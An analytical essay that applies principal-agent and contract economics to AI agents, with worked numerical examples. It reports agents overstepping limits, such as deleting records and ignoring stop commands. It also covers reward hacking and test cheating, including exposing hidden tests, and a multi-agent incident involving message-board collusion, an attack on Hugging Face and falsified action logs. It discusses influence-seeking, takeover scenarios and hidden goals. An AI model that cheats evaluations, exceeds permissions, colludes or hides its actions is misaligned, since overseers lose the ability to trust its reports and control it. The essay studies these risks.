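Kolt's contrast therefore needs a third category, for agents that skilfully pursue the wrong objective without any self-interest. Kolt discusses such cases when he covers badly specified goals. He also notes limited but growing evidence that AI systems pursue interests of their own, and agents that hide those interests raise further problems.

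### Contracts that leave things out

Economists have long studied contracts that don't cover every situation. A complete contingent contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, and a court or somebody else would enforce it, but nobody can write one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The order looks complete, but it doesn't cover rotten peas or a hurricane that destroys the crop.

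People leave such gaps partly because they can't think of everything and partly because thinking costs time. An extra clause is worth writing only if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the situation arises, L the loss if the contract doesn't cover it, and c the cost of writing the clause. Suppose the woman could add a line about phones locked to a foreign network. If it takes her a minute, worth 30 cents, and would prevent a loss of 100 euros in one purchase out of 1,000, it saves her only 10 cents on average, so she should leave it out. A supplier with a million such customers could write the same line once and save them 100,000 euros. Suppliers should therefore cover far more situations than a user would, though they can cover only the ones that many users share.

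Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, argue that an AI system's reward function is also an incomplete contract. The function assigns a number R(s, a) to every action a in every situation s. Designers get the numbers right for the situations they thought about, but the numbers for other situations may be wrong. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to circle around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such errors routine, predictable and largely unavoidable.

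The comparison has an obvious weakness, which they discuss. An employee has her own interests before she signs anything, while an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so the two should want the same thing. But once training starts with a faulty reward function, the system's behaviour serves that function and the designer's serves her real aims. Each may then do well at the other's expense, even without any selfishness. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, if R measures what the principal wants and R′ is what the designer wrote down, the residual loss is

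R(a\*) − R(a′),

where a\* is the best action by R and a′ is the best by R′. The shopping agent that scored itself by low prices could have left the woman 110 euros better off but left her 50 euros worse off, a residual loss of 160 euros.

### The robot and the vase

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) explains how human contracts work despite their gaps. It borrows an example from a 2016 paper on AI accidents, in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When the robot starts real work, a vase stands in its path, but its reward depends only on the boxes.

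Suppose a straight trip takes ten seconds and a trip around the vase takes twelve. In an hour the robot can move 360 boxes if it knocks over the vase and 300 if it doesn't. The reward function gives one point per box, so the robot earns 60 more points by breaking the vase.

A person whose contract pays only for boxes would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but law, custom and the reactions of other people add implied terms to it. If she breaks the vase, her employer may charge her for it, dismiss her or tell others about it, and she may feel ashamed.

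The designer could subtract 100 points for a broken vase, but that penalty would not cover a glass lamp, which the next room may contain. Even a rule against breaking anything would be wrong in some cases. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, nobody will care about the vase. But the vase would matter again if the patients believed that it was sacred and that breaking it would harm their recovery.

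Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers can't write a community's norms into a machine, any more than they can write a complete contract. An AI agent would instead have to predict whether the people around it would condemn an action, and count that against the action when choosing what to do. They present this as a conjecture and a research plan, and do not test it.

### How much common sense language models supply

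Large language models have made the first of these abilities much easier to provide. Their training text contains many descriptions of people breaking things and of how others reacted. A current chatbot will normally recommend walking around the vase, but will change its advice if told that the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. In 2019 it was hard to see how a robot would acquire that knowledge.

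An agent may know what people would condemn and still do it. The investor's restrictions were explicit, and the Replit agent had worked acceptably for eight days before it deleted his records. Huang also describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. It began deleting messages in bulk and ignored the stop commands she sent from her phone, so she had to shut down the process by hand. According to Huang, the agent's memory system had dropped her instruction. Common sense about email could not have replaced that instruction, since many people do want an assistant to delete their junk mail.

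An agent also can't learn private facts from common sense. It may know that people value vases, but not that a particular vase came from the owner's grandmother. Anthropic's figures on Claude Code suggest that such gaps are common, since users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical information.

An agent can ask for a private fact it lacks. Kolt explains that under American agency law, human agents should work out what the principal reasonably wants, and sometimes seek clarification. He gives the example of an AI agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which site to use, what to sell and how to find customers, and asking about all of them would defeat the agent's purpose.

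An agent should ask the user a question when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of the interruption. If an interruption costs the user two euros and a wrong guess costs 100, the agent should ask when it has more than a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. But it has to estimate that chance itself, and an agent that is wrong 5 per cent of the time but puts the chance at 1 per cent will guess when it should ask.

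Incidents like these don't show how much common sense current agents have, because people rarely report the times an agent avoided harm. A fair test would give agents many tasks with obstacles that the instructions omit, vary the circumstances as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do, and count how often each agent avoids the harm, asks, or carries on.

### Rewarding only what is easy to measure

Even when a principal knows exactly what she wants, she may be able to measure only part of it. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied this problem in 1991. As Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield summarise their result, when some of an agent's tasks are harder to measure than others, it can be better to limit rewards for the measurable ones. For example, if a school pays teachers only for test results, they may improve those results but do less to encourage students' curiosity.

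A coding agent has a similar pair of tasks. Its code should pass the tests, which a computer can check in seconds, and it should be readable, so that people can change it later. Suppose that without any special reward the agent puts four units of effort into each, because it learned from code by people who cared about both. Each step by which the developer strengthens the reward for passing tests adds two units of effort to that task and takes one from readability. The value of the code is the product of the two efforts, since code that fails is useless and so, eventually, is code that nobody can understand. After w steps, this gives

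V = (4 + 2w)(4 − w) = 16 + 4w − 2w².

| Strength of the reward (w) | Effort on passing tests | Effort on readability | Value of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A mild reward for passing tests improves the code, but strengthening it beyond the first step makes the code worse even as test results improve. A developer who looked only at test results would choose the strongest reward and get worthless code. If each step reduced readability as much as it improved test results, the best choice would be no reward.

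The result depends on the two tasks competing, as they do for a person's time and attention. An agent can often do both by using more computation, at least if its owner pays for the extra tokens. Training can still favour one task over the other, because a change that makes tests pass earns a reward even if it makes the code harder to follow. The mixed findings of He and colleagues and *Not All Agents Are Equal* on the quality of agents' code don't establish whether training has this effect, because neither study shows what the developers rewarded in training.

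The developer could also try to measure readability, for example by rewarding short functions. But the agent could then split one clear function into ten short ones that make sense only together. A human reviewer would notice this, but the developer adopted the measure to avoid paying for a reviewer.

### When the measure itself stops working

In the table, a passed test still means that the code works. That no longer holds when an agent reward hacks, meaning that it scores well in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. An agent told to make a failing test pass could fix the program, but it could also delete the test or write code that just returns the answer the test expects.

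METR (2026) encountered this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before the model's release in June. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In some cases, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with its standard software for running agents.

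The cheating made it impossible to say how capable the model was. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports three estimates of its time horizon (the task length it manages half the time), which depend on how METR treats the cheating:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
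| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, partly because the suite has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Suppose a model tries each of those five once, solves two properly, fails two and cheats on one. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the cheating attempt counts as a failure, 50 per cent if it is excluded and 60 per cent if it counts as a success. The scoring of one attempt thus determines whether the model's time horizon appears to be above or below the length of those tasks.

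OpenAI gave METR access to the model and had to approve its post. The finding was still unflattering to OpenAI, whose own report also acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. The figures do not measure how often the model cheats in ordinary use. METR thinks the prompts in its testing software can affect the rate, and customers write different prompts.

More detailed instructions would solve only part of this problem. The boat-racing system broke no rule, because nobody had told it to finish the race. But METR's definition also covers strategies that the task explicitly disallows, so an agent can break the contract even where the contract has no gap.

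A buyer who chooses agents by their scores may end up with the one that cheats most. Suppose one agent completes 80 jobs out of 100 properly and fails visibly on the rest. Another completes 75 properly, fails visibly on ten and fakes 15. The faked jobs pass the buyer's automatic tests, so the second agent scores 90 against the first agent's 80, although it does less real work and leaves 15 hidden faults. Developers face the same danger in training, because a model rewarded for faking one job becomes more likely to fake the next.

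Evaluators may detect less cheating because a model cheats less or because it hides its cheating better. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide its misbehaviour, but METR was reassured by how obvious it was, because this suggested that METR would also catch more serious problems. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A detected cheating rate of 2 per cent could come from a model that cheats in 2.5 per cent of attempts and is caught four times out of five, or from one that cheats in 20 per cent and is caught one time in ten.

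The problem persisted in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's next update on public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Execution gets cheaper faster than checking

If automatic tests can mislead, a person has to examine the work itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts a widening gap between the work firms can automate and the work they can afford to verify, because computing gets cheaper and human time does not.

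Suppose an agent does a job for 100 euros and an expert checks it for 50. If the agent's price halves five times and the expert's stays the same, the job costs about 3 euros, and the check's share of the total rises from a third to 94 per cent. With 15,000 euros, a firm could at first buy 150 unchecked jobs or 100 checked ones. Now it can buy 4,800 unchecked jobs or 282 checked ones. A manager who insists on checking gives up far more output than before, even though the check costs no more and catches just as many mistakes.

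The paper sorts work into four zones by these two costs. The examples here are only illustrations:

| | People can afford to verify it | People can't afford to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone", such as converting files between formats | "Runaway Risk Zone", such as reviewing 10,000 contracts for hidden liabilities |
| Hard to automate | "Human Artisan Zone", such as repairing a leaking pipe | "Pure Tacit Zone", such as judging whom to trust with a business |

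The danger lies in the "Runaway Risk Zone", where a firm that deploys unverified agents keeps the savings while customers and others bear much of the hidden damage, as in Grace's argument about externalities. According to the paper, chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code became popular first because people can check their output in seconds.

It also predicts that there will be fewer human checkers. Experts learn their trade by doing routine work as juniors, and agents are taking over that work. This prediction fits the finding in *(Im)Paired Programming* that novices understood their code less well than experts did. Experts may also speed up their own replacement by turning what they know into training data. Firms could still pay juniors to practise without expecting useful output, as airlines do with flight simulators, but competitors that don't train checkers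 may hire them away.

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that checking takes human time, which isn't true of all work. A program can check a mathematical proof written in a suitable formal language, however long the proof took to find, and a payroll program can confirm that 5,000 salaries add up. A firm can also inspect a random sample. If it checks 300 of 4,800 jobs and finds no faults, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of them are faulty. At 50 euros a check, this costs 15,000 euros, compared with 240,000 for checking every job. Sampling works well if each fault does limited damage, but not if a single one could bankrupt the firm.

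AI could also check AI. The paper warns that this produces false confidence, because similar models tend to have the same blind spots. If two checkers each miss a fraction m of faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, both miss

m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With m at 10 per cent and no correlation, 1 per cent of faults escape both checkers. The share rises to 5.5 per cent at a correlation of 0.5, and with perfect correlation the second checker adds nothing. How much the warning matters therefore depends on the correlation. At 0.5, a second model still catches almost half of the faults the first one misses, and it may cost cents where an expert costs 50 euros. But a firm that assumed independence would expect less than a fifth as many faults to get through as really do.

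The paper's prediction is therefore most convincing for work whose quality becomes clear only years later and whose faults are rare and expensive, and least convincing for work that a program can check.

### Wider permissions, cheaper monitoring and larger losses

A firm that can't check everything has to decide what an agent may do without asking. Kolt notes that both the gains and the risks of delegation grow with its scope. The table gives invented monthly costs, in euros, for a coding agent with increasingly wide permissions.

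| The agent may, without asking | Monitoring | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest changes only | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 |
| Edit files | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Edit files and run programs | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Do anything, including change the live system | 100 | 3,000 | 3,100 |

The firm does best to let the agent edit files and run programs but keep control of the system its customers use. If a better model cut the remaining losses to a tenth, the totals would be 2,010, 930, 460 and 400 euros. Full access would then be cheapest, unless the firm started trusting the model with more important work.

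Huang gives an example from Amazon of how wide permissions can go wrong. The company had set its engineers a target of using its AI coding tool for at least 80 per cent of their weekly work. Weeks later, she writes, the tool decided to "delete and recreate" a cloud environment, which led to a 13-hour outage. The engineers had authorised the tool to help with coding, but nobody had approved deleting the environment.

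Narrow permissions don't always prevent such losses either. Huang points out that people approve single operations, while the damage may come from the whole sequence. Suppose an agent asks to delete an old backup to save space. The user agrees, because the database itself is intact. An hour later the agent asks to rebuild the database, and the user agrees again, thinking there is still a backup. Each approval seems reasonable, but the two operations together destroy the data. A firm that spends the 2,000 euros on approvals may therefore get less protection than it expects.

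To choose the right row of the table, the firm also has to know its remaining losses, and it may learn about them from the agent's own reports and test results. If the agent with full access hides most of its failures, the firm may record losses of 300 euros a month instead of 3,000. Full access then appears to cost 400 euros in total, the lowest figure in the table, but really costs 3,100.

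## What changes when an agent is more agent-like than a human

The harm from a hidden failure depends partly on how thoroughly an agent exploits the gaps in its instructions. People seldom exploit them fully. An employee who notices that her employer pays for faked work may fake an afternoon of it, but she is unlikely to spend her nights finding ways to fake a thousand jobs. An AI agent may not be restrained in the same way, so it could exploit the same gap more fully.

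How agent-like a system is depends on its capability and its coherence. Capability is how well it can achieve a result it is working towards. Coherence is how consistently its actions serve the same goals on different occasions. A thermostat is perfectly coherent but can only switch the heating on and off. A brilliant surgeon who gives up smoking every January and starts again every February is very capable but not coherent about smoking. An AI system can likewise get better at every task without pursuing any goal across tasks.

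A system can be more agent-like than a person in at least seven ways:

| Property | What the system does | What limits people |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent preferences | Chooses the same way between the same options, however someone presents them | Mood, wording, tiredness |
| Persistence | Keeps trying after it fails | Boredom, discouragement |
| Long planning | Takes steps that pay off only much later | Impatience, forgetting |
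| Few competing wants | Puts one aim above everything else | Family, friends, conscience |
| Speed | Takes many steps a minute | Reading and typing |
| Copying | Adds workers for the price of computing power | Years of training |
| Coordination among copies | Shares work and information for a common end | Rivalry, distrust, free riding |

Consistent preferences, persistence and few competing wants are aspects of coherence. Speed and ease of copying add to capability, while long-term planning and coordination require both coherence and capability. Software has always been fast and easy to copy, so a payroll program already surpasses humans in those two respects, though it poses no danger in the other five.

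### What stops people from exploiting a bad contract

Suppose a company pays its employees 40 euros for dinner on each day of travel and never asks for receipts. Someone who eats a 10-euro sandwich and claims the full amount gains 30 euros. She makes the false claim if

b > e + g + f × F,

where b is her gain, e the effort, g the price she puts on a bad conscience, f the chance that someone catches her and F what she would then lose. If the effort is worth 1 euro, her conscience 15, and one false claim in 1,000 costs her a job worth 20,000 euros to her, the right-hand side is 1 + 15 + 20 = 36 euros. She stays honest.

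With 10,000 days of travel a year, false claims could cost the company 300,000 euros, but they cost it almost nothing when employees file the claims. If the company instead lets software file them and scores it by the money it recovers, the software will claim the full 40 euros every time, because it has no conscience and no job to lose. The rule was always bad, but the employees' restraint had hidden the problem.

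Laziness also protects employers, because people stop looking for loopholes. Suppose a person and a program both have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a loophole on each attempt. A person who gives up after 20 attempts has a 2 per cent chance of finding one, while a program that makes 5,000 attempts has a chance of over 99 per cent, only because it keeps trying.

Divided loyalties usually harm the principal, but they also limit the damage from a bad instruction. A salesman who likes a customer may refuse to mislead her, and a fraud that needs ten people can fail because one of them tells his wife.

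All these limits also make people worse at useful work. The company would welcome 5,000 attempts if the program were searching for a new drug. Stronger agency therefore increases both the benefits of a good contract and the harm from a bad one. AI agents also have some restraints, but developers have to train them to refuse harmful requests, whereas an employer can usually count on a new recruit having some restraints already.

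### Christiano's fear and Hanson's reply

In 2019 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden attack. The economist Robin Hanson quotes his scenario at length, and disputes it, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*

Christiano's scenario begins with the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. To persuade Bob to vote for Alice, a system can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but it can't use trial and error to help him decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Christiano argues that machine learning will widen this gap because it is so good at pursuing whatever people can measure over short periods. In his scenario, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, police forces reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security, and there may never be a moment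 when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

Christiano also fears systems that seek influence. Money, computing power and trust help with almost any goal, so systems with many different goals might pursue them. Such a system would do well on every test its overseers set, because passing lets it spread. Suppose 10 systems out of 1,000 seek influence and always pass, the others pass 90 per cent of the time, and developers replace those that fail with copies of those that pass. After 50 rounds of testing, about two thirds of the systems would seek influence. Christiano thinks so many automated systems could eventually fail together that people could not recover.

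Hanson replies that this is an agency problem, which economists have studied for decades. He thinks agency losses plausibly grow roughly in proportion to the value at stake. If an agent produces 100 euros of value and 10 are lost to waste or rent, the principal keeps 90. If a better agent produces 200 and 20 are lost, she keeps 180. The better agent would leave her worse off only if the share lost rose from 10 per cent to more than 55.

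Nor has the literature found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are as clever as an agent can be, and they typically find modest rents. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, use a gold mine to illustrate such a model:

1. A worker can dig hard or shirk, and the owner sees only the result, which is worth $2,000 if it is good and $500 if it is poor. Hard work raises the chance of a good result from one third to two thirds.
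2. On a fixed wage the worker shirks, and the owner makes $1,000 on average.
3. A $100 bonus for a good result makes hard work worthwhile and raises the owner's average to about $1,433.

Suppose the extra effort costs the worker the equivalent of $33. His bonus averages $67, so his rent is $34, or about 2 per cent of the $1,500 the mine now yields. A cleverer worker would get no more, because this worker already makes the best choice available.

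Hanson then asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs advisers to run the kingdom. He suspects the child does better, not worse, with smarter advisers. If an honest fool raises a million in taxes and a clever treasurer raises 1.5 million but keeps 100,000, the child should hire the treasurer. He thinks people who believe AI is radically different should have to show why. He adds that even severe agency problems with AI would not justify working on them so far in advance. That argument was stronger in 2019, when nobody sold agents like today's.

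### Modest rents, large losses

In February 2020 the researchers Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether the principal-agent literature conflicts with such fears. Christiano told them he did not think his scenario implied enormous rents. AI systems would earn ordinary rents from ordinary jobs, and the main loss would come later, when they used the wealth and influence they had gathered. If an employee saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, her rent does not include that harm. Carlier and Davidson concluded that rents are too narrow a measure.

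Small rents can compound into a large share of wealth. Suppose AI systems start with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest everything at 7 per cent a year, while people spend most of their income, so their wealth grows by 2 per cent a year. After 100 years, people are seven times as rich, but the AI systems own 55 per cent of everything. People could then be better off than ever but no longer control most of the economy.

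A system needs coherence as well as capability to turn rents into influence, because it must save the rents and later spend them on the same ends. A system that its owner switches off after each task can't carry anything forward, however capable it is, unless it leaves something behind for its successors.

Carlier and Davidson also found that the models rarely include an agent cleverer than its principal. After searching widely and asking specialists in contract theory, they knew of only two papers in which the principal was less rational. In the standard models, perfect rationality means choosing the best action from a list that the principal also knows. The miner's list has two actions. If he could also sell the mine's pumps for $5,000 and leave the country, the $100 bonus would not matter. In real life, a cleverer agent may think of actions that never occurred to the principal, and the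 standard models leave that possibility out.

The models' conclusions can also change when their assumptions change slightly, so a result about miners may not hold for other work. Carlier and Davidson still thought that new models could help estimate the rents of AI agents. These rents would be higher if the agents were harder to monitor, but competition between agents that anyone can copy would lower them.

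Hanson answered that he had only put the burden of argument on the other side. He wrote that real principals overlook things all the time, and that economists would have had good reason to model this if it caused much of the trouble with agents.

### When nobody can punish the agent

Most agency models assume that courts enforce contracts. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong takes up the example of young rulers and lists some whose advisers removed them. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, Richard III, who probably had him killed. The ten-year-old Athitayawong ruled Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, for 36 days before his main administrator deposed him. Armstrong argues that Hanson, by looking at economics rather than politics, chose cases in which strong institutions punish serious abuse. Without such institutions, most of the literature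 becomes irrelevant.

An adviser who seizes the throne sets both f and F to zero in the formula for false expense claims, because nobody is left who could punish him. Whether he seizes it depends on his conscience and the effort required. His intelligence matters because a cleverer adviser needs less effort to succeed.

A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little. If advisers deposed child rulers and adult rulers at the same rate, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser made no difference, and Armstrong gave neither rate. Another commenter expected smarter agents to make outcomes more extreme, with bigger successes and worse failures. That would raise the risk of catastrophe even if Hanson's claim about the average is right.

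Carlier and Davidson thought contracts would probably remain enforceable while AI systems were about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforced them. They also expected people to stop using AI agents that they could not hold to a contract. But that requires people to notice the problem in time, which Edward V's contemporaries failed to do.

The goals a developer gives an AI agent may matter more than any legal agreement. One commenter saw those goals as a self-enforcing contract, because the system acts on them without being forced to. The danger then is that the goals leave something out, and a more coherent system would follow a faulty goal more faithfully.

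### The search for a model

Hanson said in the later discussion that models with limited principals and perfectly rational agents existed and did not show huge added rents. When a commenter asked which models he meant, he replied with links to literature searches and three papers. The commenter found that each paper had either a perfectly rational principal or equal limits on the principal and the agent.

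Carlier and Davidson found one model that comes close to the request. In it, an employer doesn't know that the manager she hires can improve this year's results at the expense of later ones. Suppose honest work earns 100,000 euros in each of two years, while manipulation earns 140,000 in the first year and nothing in the second. A manager who gets 10 per cent of the first year's profit earns 4,000 more by manipulating, and the employer loses 60,000 in total profit. An employer who knew the manager could do this would base the bonus on both years.

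Economists whom Carlier and Davidson consulted thought such models offered little insight, because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. If the principal overlooks a ruinous action that suits the agent, the result is ruin. Hanson replied that the supply and demand model is just as simple and still useful. The two sides disagree about how often principals overlook something ruinous, which the model can't determine.

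*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than one for one. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish mutants from machines that work properly, the mutants take over in every stable outcome. All economic activity then consists of machines making machines, and people consume nothing.

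This is the kind of concrete model Hanson asked for, in that it shows a severe failure. But the mutants only need to multiply and pass for ordinary machines. They don't need to be clever, or even to have goals. The model therefore supports worries about copying and poor monitoring more than worries about intelligence.

### Hanson's list, applied to AI agents

Hanson names several things that do make agency harder, and present AI agents differ from employees on most of them.

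Rauba and colleagues identify three sources of hidden information in AI agents: an agent has read material that its supervisor has not, nobody can reliably translate the numbers inside its model into reasons, and it may not disclose its reasoning or may produce an explanation only afterwards. Hidden actions should be a smaller problem with AI agents than with people, because a firm can record everything an agent does, as long as the records are accurate.

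Agency problems are also harder to solve when outcomes are difficult to observe or depend heavily on luck. If software misses a clause when reviewing a contract, the law firm finds out no sooner than if a lawyer had missed it. Luck also plays a large part, since the same model can solve a task on one run and fail on the next, though repeated trials show its average performance.

A model's impatience is hard to assess because it can depend on how the question is worded. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later outcomes. When the question named no time horizon, a subset of the models gave the same answer in 92 to 98 per cent of cases regardless of the order of the options. But changing the scenario, for instance by asking as the head of a household, moved some models' preference for the later outcome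 by more than 20 percentage points.

Risk aversion matters in agency theory because a cautious employee wants extra pay for accepting a bonus that depends on luck. AI agents get no bonus, so that cost disappears, but their caution can still affect how they invest the principal's money. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between investments with different returns and risks. All twelve were risk averse, but to different degrees, so a client who says nothing about risk gets a different portfolio depending on the model's supplier. The researchers were also able to train one model to show a chosen level of caution.

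Agents with unique skills can charge more for them. Copying makes this harder for AI agents, because a firm can rent another copy of the same model or a similar one from a competitor. However, Hadfield and Koh point out that copies also make the same mistakes, so those mistakes don't cancel out across the economy.

Hanson also lists agency as harder when principals can threaten more extreme outcomes. This is surprising, since harsher threats usually make an agent easier to control, and he doesn't explain it. The claim hardly matters for AI agents because, as Kolt observed, fines and dismissal don't deter software.

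The last item is coordination between agents. A principal often relies on agents to compete with each other or report each other's misconduct, and both safeguards fail if the agents work together. In 2019 there was little evidence on whether AI agents would work together outside experiments designed to test this.

### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on a set of exercises. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. By mistake, many received an impossible task, and some looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company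 that hosts AI models and data.

The agents were trying to pass their tests, and their reward hacking reached a scale that no single agent could have managed. Within four hours they had a general method of producing the expected answers without doing the exercises, according to one investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

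They also divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active, and 9 of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that traced back to it. The agents developed conventions for claiming, pausing and vetoing tasks. When one agent's run ended, others carried on with its project.

Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Human conspirators struggle to do this because each would prefer that someone else take the risk. Suppose an experiment makes one agent fail its task but raises the other 699 agents' chance of success by one percentage point each. The group gains about seven successes and loses one, but a selfish agent would refuse to run the experiment. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the agents did not free ride and often helped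 others with no benefit to their own task.

This fits the coordination property very well, but the consistent preferences property less well. An agent that cared only about its own score would not have volunteered. The agents may have treated the group's success as their own, or imitated how people behave in teams, and we can't tell which from their messages alone.

Persistence also mattered. An unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent carried out most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, accounted for only about 5 per cent. But at least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, according to the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

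The incident also weakens the argument that firms can rely on complete records. In over 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. Greenblatt describes the cases they saw as small tests that were easy to notice. He adds that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

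In the gravest interpretation, Cotra considers the incident more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier to AI taking control, starting with the company that built it. She stresses that this is her personal view. A reader suggested a simpler description, that the systems were trying very hard to complete a task and found that communication and concealment helped. If so, the agents were highly capable and persistent, but their goal might have ended with the test. The evidence published so far fits both interpretations.

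Three researchers spent only six days investigating at OpenAI, and they had so much material that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove confidential information. The agents under investigation had been using similar message boards in training since May, but the investigators were not asked to examine that period. METR has since called for deeper inquiries into such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These would examine, for instance, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. If so, the developer could change the training, but behaviour without such a cause would be harder to prevent.

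### Do AI systems choose consistently?

Economists test consistency by looking for choices that no single set of preferences could explain. Suppose a shopper has 12 euros. When apples cost 1 euro and pears 2, she buys two apples and five pears. When the prices are swapped, she buys five apples and two pears. Each time, she could have bought the other basket for 9 euros. Her first choice suggests she prefers the basket with more pears, and her second suggests the reverse.

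On a common index of consistency, a shopper who may have wasted up to a quarter of her money scores 9/12, or 0.75, and a perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews a test by Chen and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in decisions about risk, time, food and sharing with others. It did better than people in comparable experiments. But the test had few decisions, and each involved only two goods, so an inconsistent chooser had little opportunity to make inconsistent choices.

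More recent tests point in the same direction. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared models and people in risky choices. All the models seemed rather decisive, especially compared with the people. Models trained to reason were generally more decisive than conversational ones, and the two groups differed even more in consistency. The reasoning models also came closer to an ideal maximiser. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as different policies. A ranking inferred from some of each model's choices predicted, on average, 94 per cent of the rest.

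Hadfield and Koh caution against concluding that AI models already behave like the agents in economics textbooks, because the evidence is thin and the models change quickly. They see why someone might think so, since developers build AI systems by optimisation and train them partly on economics textbooks. But even if a system does optimise, they add, its makers can't be sure what it is optimising.

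The twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested ranked investments consistently and avoided ones that were plainly worse. But reordering the options, or adding a third that nobody should choose, could change how strongly a model preferred one over another. This would rarely change a clear preference, but it could decide a close one. An online shop could exploit that by rearranging its page.

Context can matter even more. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that models' rankings of countries shifted substantially with the setting in which the models were used. Their rankings of 50 varied outcomes stayed mostly stable, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another changed by large factors. A person may also give different advice at work and at home, but she usually knows that both opinions are hers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that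 the results of consistency tests vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a different gap, in which a model's answers may follow a consistent ranking that doesn't motivate what it does. Similarly, a person can consistently say that exercise matters more than television and still spend every evening watching television. Agency costs depend more on what the model does than on what it says it prefers.

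Tests of skill don't measure coherence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) compared models with 50 people at gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it. With long reasoning, the models matched or exceeded the people at drawing conclusions but not at deciding what evidence to gather. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) found that larger and more advanced models often gave more rational answers about what is true, but their answers about what they preferred became more like people's. So greater capability doesn't reliably make a model as consistent as the textbook rational agent.

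Andrews stresses that a coherent model, one that satisfies every axiom of rational choice, can still have terrible goals. An owner who trains an agent to be more consistent without checking its aims might only make it better at pursuing the wrong ones.

### Evidence of hidden goals

Rauba and colleagues go beyond the consistency tests and argue that AI agents sometimes pursue hidden goals. They treat this as an ordinary agency problem. A system that hides its aims before deployment is like a seller who hides a car's faults, and one that secretly does worse work afterwards is like the miner who shirks.

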